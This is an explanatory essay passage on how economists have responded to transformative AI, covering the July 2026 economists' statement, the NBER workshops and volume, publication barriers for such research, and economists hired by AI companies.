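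More than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed the statement, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to The Decoder, the laureates included Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number of signatures was approaching 2,000 two days later. Krugman and the historian Niall Ferguson, who are far apart politically, both signed, as did Jason Furman and Gita Gopinath, who have both worked in economic policy.

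The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organize the statement. AI companies benefit when people believe their products could transform the economy. But they have less to gain from a call for guardrails, and most of the first signers were academics.

#### An admission of ignorance

In *We are driving in the fog*, Lichtenberg (2026) interprets the statement as economists admitting that they cannot predict what is coming. The title comes from Cunningham, who said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release that it is "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next".

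Lichtenberg illustrates the problem with a comparison by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who did not sign the statement. Slok compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Two use records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The other three use experts' judgments, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and the AI skills employers mention in job advertisements. The measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, who are among the workers people worry about most. Estimates like Acemoglu's begin with a measure of exposure, so better data on what workers use AI for would improve forecasts whoever is right about growth.

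#### Cochrane's objection

The economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution saw the same ignorance as a reason not to act. He objected on X that the statement would have policymakers act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine and blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

Korinek gave a partial answer in the press release. He said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This is a good argument for measures that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as unemployment insurance that expands automatically, but a much weaker one for steering companies now toward particular kinds of AI. A government that steered them away from a useful technology could lose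 its benefits for years without finding out what it had missed.

Acemoglu wants this kind of steering. He wrote on X that the current focus on AGI is "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" and that redirecting AI must be a first priority. Korinek was working for a company that many people would say is pursuing AGI. Both could sign the statement because it names no policies. Axios attributes the broad agreement to wording that is "tight and vague". That vagueness also makes Cochrane's objection hard to answer, because nobody knows which guardrails the signers would choose.

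### How to sign and still forecast modest growth

Economists could sign the statement without forecasting fast growth. Silicon Canals points out that the statement's "may" and "could" acknowledge uncertainty, and UVA Darden (2026) describes it as one contribution to an unsettled debate about the pace and scale of change. An economist who sees a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth would give a median forecast of 2 percent, but could reasonably think that governments should prepare for 10 percent.

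A twentyfold increase in output would be about as large as the rise in living standards since industrialization. It would take about 120 years at 2.5 percent annual growth, 87 years at 3.5 percent and 44 years at 7 percent. The median economist in the survey gave a 10 percent chance of growth of 7 percent or more in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. Combined with a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, this implies about a 1.4 percent chance of such growth, not counting fast growth in the other scenarios.

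In the calculation near the start of the case for studying TAI early, even a 1 percent probability justified $300 million of research. Someone who accepted that calculation could sign the statement to support the research while expecting ordinary growth. The calculation does not justify the statement's other demand, for guardrails and institutions, because those could cost far more than research.

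A signer could also expect large harm without much growth. Suppose companies replace a million clerks who each earn $50,000 a year with software that costs $48,000 a year per clerk. The companies save $2 billion a year, less than a hundredth of a percent of American GDP, while the clerks lose up to $50 billion a year in pay until they find other work. Acemoglu's position is close to this, and Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about disruption in the near term.

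The statement's ten-year period also refers to how powerful AI may become. The statement gives no date for the economic transformation, so an economist who expects AI to advance quickly but companies to adopt it slowly could agree with every sentence and still forecast 2.5 percent growth for the next decade.

The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of what economists expect. The organizers could have learned much more by asking each signer one further question, such as how likely it is that American growth will average more than 7 percent over some five-year period before 2050.

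## Workshops, journals and the reasons economists held back

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal had been recruiting economists to the subject for more than two years, mostly through workshops and publications that invite their authors, when they helped release the July 2026 statement. Getting papers past the referees of economics journals proved harder. Several of the economists who built the field now work for AI companies.

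### From Asilomar to Stanford

The research agenda grew partly out of an early workshop, held in March 2024 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. In the agenda's first draft, the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors thank the workshop's participants for their suggestions, and Trammell and Basil Halperin for research assistance. The circle was small. Trammell and Halperin both later helped run the survey of economists, and Halperin also co-wrote the paper on automated AI research.

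Two more workshops followed in September 2025. Windfall Trust, an organization concerned with how societies could share the gains from AI, held one of them. In 2026, it held another in Washington for more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy.

The NBER held the other September workshop, at Stanford. It set aside more time for discussing each paper than for presenting it, with 20 minutes for the authors, 10 for a discussant and 20 for questions. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft supported the event.

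Brynjolfsson opened by saying that economists needed to "radically increase" their attention to AI, and then asked the authors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal read from Daniel Kahneman's talk at the NBER's first AI conference, in 2017. Kahneman had called the brain a computer made of meat, with "no magic there", and thought that machines would have the advantage of being less erratic than people.

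Not everyone complied with Brynjolfsson's request. Tom Cunningham observed that about half of the papers still discussed existing AI. The published volume divides in roughly the same way, judging by the summaries in Agrawal and colleagues' introduction. Eight of the sixteen chapters apply only to AI that is close to a "country of geniuses", including Restrepo's on wages, Korinek and Lockwood's on taxation and Charles Jones's on extinction risk. The other eight would apply at least in part to AI that companies could already buy in 2025. The clearest example is Manning and Aguirre's study of which workers could adapt to losing their jobs. The line between the two groups is blurry, and another reader might classify two or three chapters differently.

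Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb followed the request most literally. Their chapter, *Genius on Demand*, distinguishes routine knowledge workers, who apply what is known, from geniuses, who create new knowledge. When AI makes geniuses plentiful, companies at first have little use for them, because managers have designed the work so that nobody needs to solve an unusual problem. An insurer, for example, may reject every claim that doesn't fit its forms. It has no work for a genius until it redesigns the process to investigate those claims.

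Studying existing AI may have been a reasonable response to the assignment. If the technology develops more slowly than AI companies predict, the chapters that don't assume genius-level AI will be the more useful ones.

The volume also differs from the July 2026 statement in making no policy recommendations, which NBER guidelines do not allow. Korinek and Lockwood could derive the best tax rate on AI under given assumptions, but they could not urge a government to adopt it. The three organizers had to call for action elsewhere.

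### Why economists held back

Some economists held back because they doubt that TAI is coming soon. Joel Becker, a colleague of Cunningham's at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks economists should be more worried than they are, given their own beliefs. In *Economists, mobilize*, he asks how many would disagree with an argument of Cunningham's. Cunningham argues that there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, that this would be an unprecedented shock to society, and that the profession should therefore treat it as urgently as it would a world war or COVID.

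In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists on average gave a 14 percent probability to a scenario that also includes highly capable robots and arrives by the end of 2030, so many of them would probably accept the first step. But they seem to reject the second, because their median growth forecast for that scenario was about 3.5 percent a year, a rate the United States exceeded in the late 1990s.

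A 14 percent chance also gives each economist a sensible reason to work on something else, since a paper about ordinary AI is useful in the other 86 percent of cases. But if every economist reasons this way, nobody studies the case with the highest stakes. This is an argument for the profession to move some economists to that case, even if none of them changes their forecast.

#### The preference for hard methods

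In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) blame the profession's methods for its short-termism. They wrote the essay for a book on longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should figure prominently in our decisions. Following the Nobel laureate George Akerlof, they say economists have come to prize "hardness", meaning formal mathematics, numerical data and clean evidence of cause and effect.

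According to Noy and Noy, nearly every economics paper is one of three kinds. A theory paper proves something general about a mechanism. An empirical paper estimates what a specific change, such as smaller school classes, did to a specific outcome. A structural paper puts estimated numbers into a model of a particular part of the economy. A study of how governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion would fit none of the three, because it would have to mix theory, expert forecasts and small amounts of recent data.

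They think the same preference damaged climate economics. In an influential model by William Nordhaus, the share of world output lost to climate change is 0.00236 times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. Three degrees of warming would cost 2.1 percent of output, and six degrees would cost 8.5 percent. The formula is easy to work with, but it omits the small chance of a disaster that would cost far more. Economists left out such disasters because they had little past data on them and would not use experts' guesses instead.

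Noy and Noy concluded in December 2022 that work on TAI "faces steep barriers to publication". They named papers by some of the most respected economists, including Aghion, Jones and Jones's chapter and Trammell and Korinek's survey. All were unpublished or in books, where economists tend to think papers go when good journals would not take them.

Economists' preferred methods are much better suited to studying existing AI. In July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, *Science* published an experiment by Shakked Noy, one of the essay's two authors, and Whitney Zhang on how the chatbot affected professional writing. Economists who can run a clean experiment on a widely discussed product have an obvious reason to do so instead of writing about a hypothetical one.

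The preference for hard methods explains the shortage of empirical work better than the shortage of theory. Nobody can measure the effects of a technology that doesn't exist. But growth theorists already had most of the tools they needed, and Noy and Noy themselves say that economics does well at abstract frameworks for the long run. Some empirical work is possible even now, since economists could use data on current AI to start estimating some of the numbers that the disagreements about growth depend on.

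Becker dismisses "applied micro studies of yesterday's AI", but he also asks for applied studies of today's AI, namely randomized trials on real technical work and surveys that follow the same workers over time. His complaint therefore seems to be about the choice of question. He wants to know how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, which a study of call centers won't show.

#### Whether economics has anything to add

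Some people think economists have been quiet because they have little to say. Economics studies how people allocate scarce resources, and in the extreme scenarios either nothing is scarce or nobody is left. In June 2025, for example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible living standards that included a line for human extinction, which drops to zero.

This is the weakest of the reasons. In most of the models of full automation, something such as land, minerals or computing power stays scarce, and who owns it determines who is rich. Even the extinction line raises the economic question of how much to spend on avoiding extinction, which Charles Jones tried to answer.

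#### The fear of looking like a crank

Economists may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. Becker says that talking to economists about AI reminds him of flying home to London in March 2020, when the epidemic there was about two weeks behind the one he had left. He wore gloves and a mask, and his family laughed at him. He accepts that colleagues may take an economist who works on TAI for a crank, but thinks the work is worth that risk. He says he knows tenured professors at top departments who privately agree with him.

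If so, a few people speaking up could make a large difference, in what Becker calls a preference cascade. Suppose five economists privately take TAI seriously. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all five end up speaking. But if the second economist waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first ever speaks, and an outsider would conclude that the other four see nothing to worry about.

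The rush to sign the July 2026 statement looks a little like such a cascade, though people could sign without believing that TAI was likely.

The career risk of speaking up depends a great deal on seniority. Korinek spent his early career on financial crises and turned to AI in 2015. He told Cole that he warned his future colleagues at the University of Virginia about the change before he joined them, and that they were supportive. A doctoral student has no earlier record to rely on. Tenure depends heavily on publishing in five journals, and Noy and Noy call longtermist research a bad career move for students who want an academic job.

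They recommended winning over the senior economists who edit journals and influence hiring, because change comes more easily from the top in such a centralized profession. Much of what has happened since fits that advice. The organizers of the Stanford workshop are all established professors, and they worked through an institution whose working papers most economists already read.

### Where the papers appeared

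Jakub Growiec, co-author of *The Economics of p(doom)*, says conference audiences received the paper well, but seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, a journal about anticipating the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope. Growiec calls publishing academic papers on TAI "a nightmare" and says this is partly because editors prefer to play it safe.

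An eighth journal sent the paper to referees, who recommended against publishing it. One complained that the probabilities were highly subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replies that nobody can measure how often humanity has lost control of superhuman AI. He also says the argument doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, because even a very small risk of extinction usually justifies spending more on safety.

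He is right that the data cannot exist, but the referee had a point. In the corrected version of Charles Jones's model, the size of the risk determines whether it makes sense to spend heavily on safety or to spend nothing. Growiec and Prettner use a different model, but if a conclusion can depend that much on a guessed number, a referee may reasonably ask where the guess came from.

Seven rejections in a row are suggestive but not conclusive. If journals turned away half of all submissions without review, and did so at random, fewer than one paper in a hundred would be rejected seven times in a row. If they turned away 70 percent, about one in twelve would be. But rejections aren't random, since a paper that one editor finds unsuitable will often seem unsuitable to the next. A comparison with how the same authors' papers on other subjects fared at the same journals would be better evidence.

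Journals did publish other papers on the subject. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* appeared in one of the American Economic Association's journals in 2021, a year before Noy and Noy wrote. Growiec himself published *Existential risk from transformative AI* in a Lithuanian journal in 2024. The table separates outlets that invite or commission their authors from those where anyone can submit a paper and referees help decide what is published.

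| Work | Where it appeared | Kind of outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models | Global Priorities Institute, 2020; NBER, October 2023 | Working paper |
| | *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026 | Invited |
| Nordhaus on the economic singularity | *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, 2021 | Refereed |
| Korinek and Suh's scenarios | NBER, March 2024 | Working paper |
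| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024 | Refereed |
| Growiec on existential risk | *Technological and Economic Development of Economy*, November 2024 | Refereed |
| The research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | NBER, September 2025 | Working paper |
| | *Communications of the ACM*, November 2026 | Computer science magazine |
| The sixteen chapters of *The Economics of Transformative AI* | University of Chicago Press, September 2026 | Invited |

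The NBER's own page for the chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025) gives 2025 as the book's date, so citations of the volume vary.

Two of the refereed papers are in well-regarded journals, so there is no absolute barrier. But Nordhaus already had a Nobel prize and Jones was one of the best-known growth theorists in the world, so their success is weak evidence about the chances of an unknown author with an equally good paper. None of the outlets in the table is one of the five journals that matter most for tenure, and the three most visible publications of 2026 (the survey, the agenda and the NBER volume) were all published outside ordinary economics journals.

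Work on topics close to TAI has appeared in top journals when economists presented it as a contribution to an established debate. The *American Economic Review* published Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of automation and new tasks in 2018, and many later models of full automation build on it. Growiec has likewise found small modifications of the existing literature far easier to publish, though he fears that the results are often irrelevant to what AI will do.

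#### What invited outlets lose

Invited publication is fast, and the NBER could put chapters online within months of the workshop. Trammell and Korinek's survey first appeared as a working paper before ChatGPT was released, and took six years to reach the *Annual Review*.

Working papers and edited volumes are checked less rigorously than journal articles. Growiec considers both inferior to peer review, partly because contributors to edited volumes often choose their own reviewers. Two errors in this literature support his view. Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2019 chapter contains a faulty singularity proof, and Jones's paper on safety spending appears to confuse years with decades. Journal referees might have caught either error, although they miss errors too.

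Growiec would like a new mainstream journal for the subject. Its referees would at least know the literature, and authors would no longer have to explain why anyone should consider superhuman AI. But a specialized journal could not give a young economist as much credit as a top-five journal, and its referees might too readily accept assumptions that other economists would question. Open evaluation like The Unjournal's may be an easier remedy. The Unjournal found the error in the proof, and it can start evaluating a working paper as soon as it is online.

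### Economists inside the AI companies

*Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies*, a 2019 article, reported that hundreds of economists with doctorates had joined technology companies in the preceding five years to work on problems such as pricing and platform design. The recent hires instead study how their employers' products will affect everyone else.

In June 2025, Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* that Korinek had become one of ten economic advisers to Anthropic. He was therefore already advising the company when he helped organize the NBER workshop, whose central assumption was a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that he would take leave from his university to join its economic research team and lead a study of how TAI could reshape economic activity.

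Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that Charles Jones of Stanford later went to Anthropic too, and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago to Google DeepMind. Both are also on leave from their universities. Ronnie Chatterji, who co-wrote the NBER volume's chapter on how firms reorganize, is OpenAI's chief economist. Zoë Hitzig, Brynjolfsson's co-author on central planning, worked at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. At least four of the volume's contributors were working for AI companies by the time it came out.

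The attractions Tiku mentions are better pay, possible stock options, and computing power and data that no university has. An economist who believes TAI could arrive within a few years may also prefer to work where people are building it.

#### The worry about independence

Critics worry most about what these economists will not be allowed to publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic supports, told Tiku that Exxon would not let its employees write whatever they wanted about climate change. He says former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers stopped them from publishing, but he would not name the companies.

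A more specific allegation concerns OpenAI. Four people told Wired that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). One of those who left was Cunningham, in September 2025. OpenAI says it has only widened the team's scope. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they said, but four people giving the same account is stronger evidence than Carson's reference to unnamed companies.

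The prospect of being hired could influence economists who never leave their universities. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that most of the people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of one day working for Anthropic. Such people might avoid certain questions without anyone asking them to, and no disclosure form would reveal it. Frazier (2026) raises the related concern in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the experts it needs to govern what the companies build.

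#### The companies' reply

The companies answer that they are supplying better information that governments need. A Google spokesperson told Tiku that decision-makers need more data to respond to what is actually happening. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that the company's research is valuable even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Chatterji has said that publishing quickly helps policymakers while they can still act.

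Anthropic published 2030 scenarios that Korinek and Jones helped write, the most extreme of which includes very high unemployment among cognitive workers. This shows that the company does not suppress all bad news, but it is weak evidence of independence, because investors can also take a forecast of mass unemployment as a sign that the product is extremely powerful. A company would give stronger evidence by publishing findings that its customers were getting much less out of AI than they thought, or that one of its own products had put a particular group of people out of work.

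Economists who work at AI companies may also be able to change what those companies do. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, wants to find out whether the company can steer its technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them. Acemoglu has been asking for something very close to this, and no professor could try it from a university. McCrory says he doesn't know whether it is possible. If it turned out to be possible but expensive, the company's decision about whether to do it would show how much influence its economists have.

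Google also supports economists without employing them. On its page *AI and economy researchers*, it offers a first group of scholars $100,000 each in unrestricted funding, along with computing power and early access to its models, for what it calls independent inquiries. They keep their university jobs and can publish what they like. But early access is valuable to a researcher, and Google can choose not to renew it.

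AI companies' data may be less decisive than the competition for economists suggests. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time, pushed the company to share figures on how people use ChatGPT. When policymakers asked her about the figures at a summit in India, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with a chatbot provide only partial information. They don't show whether the worker's employer is about to replace her with an AI agent. To find that out, economists need payroll records and employer surveys, which they can collect without working for an AI company.
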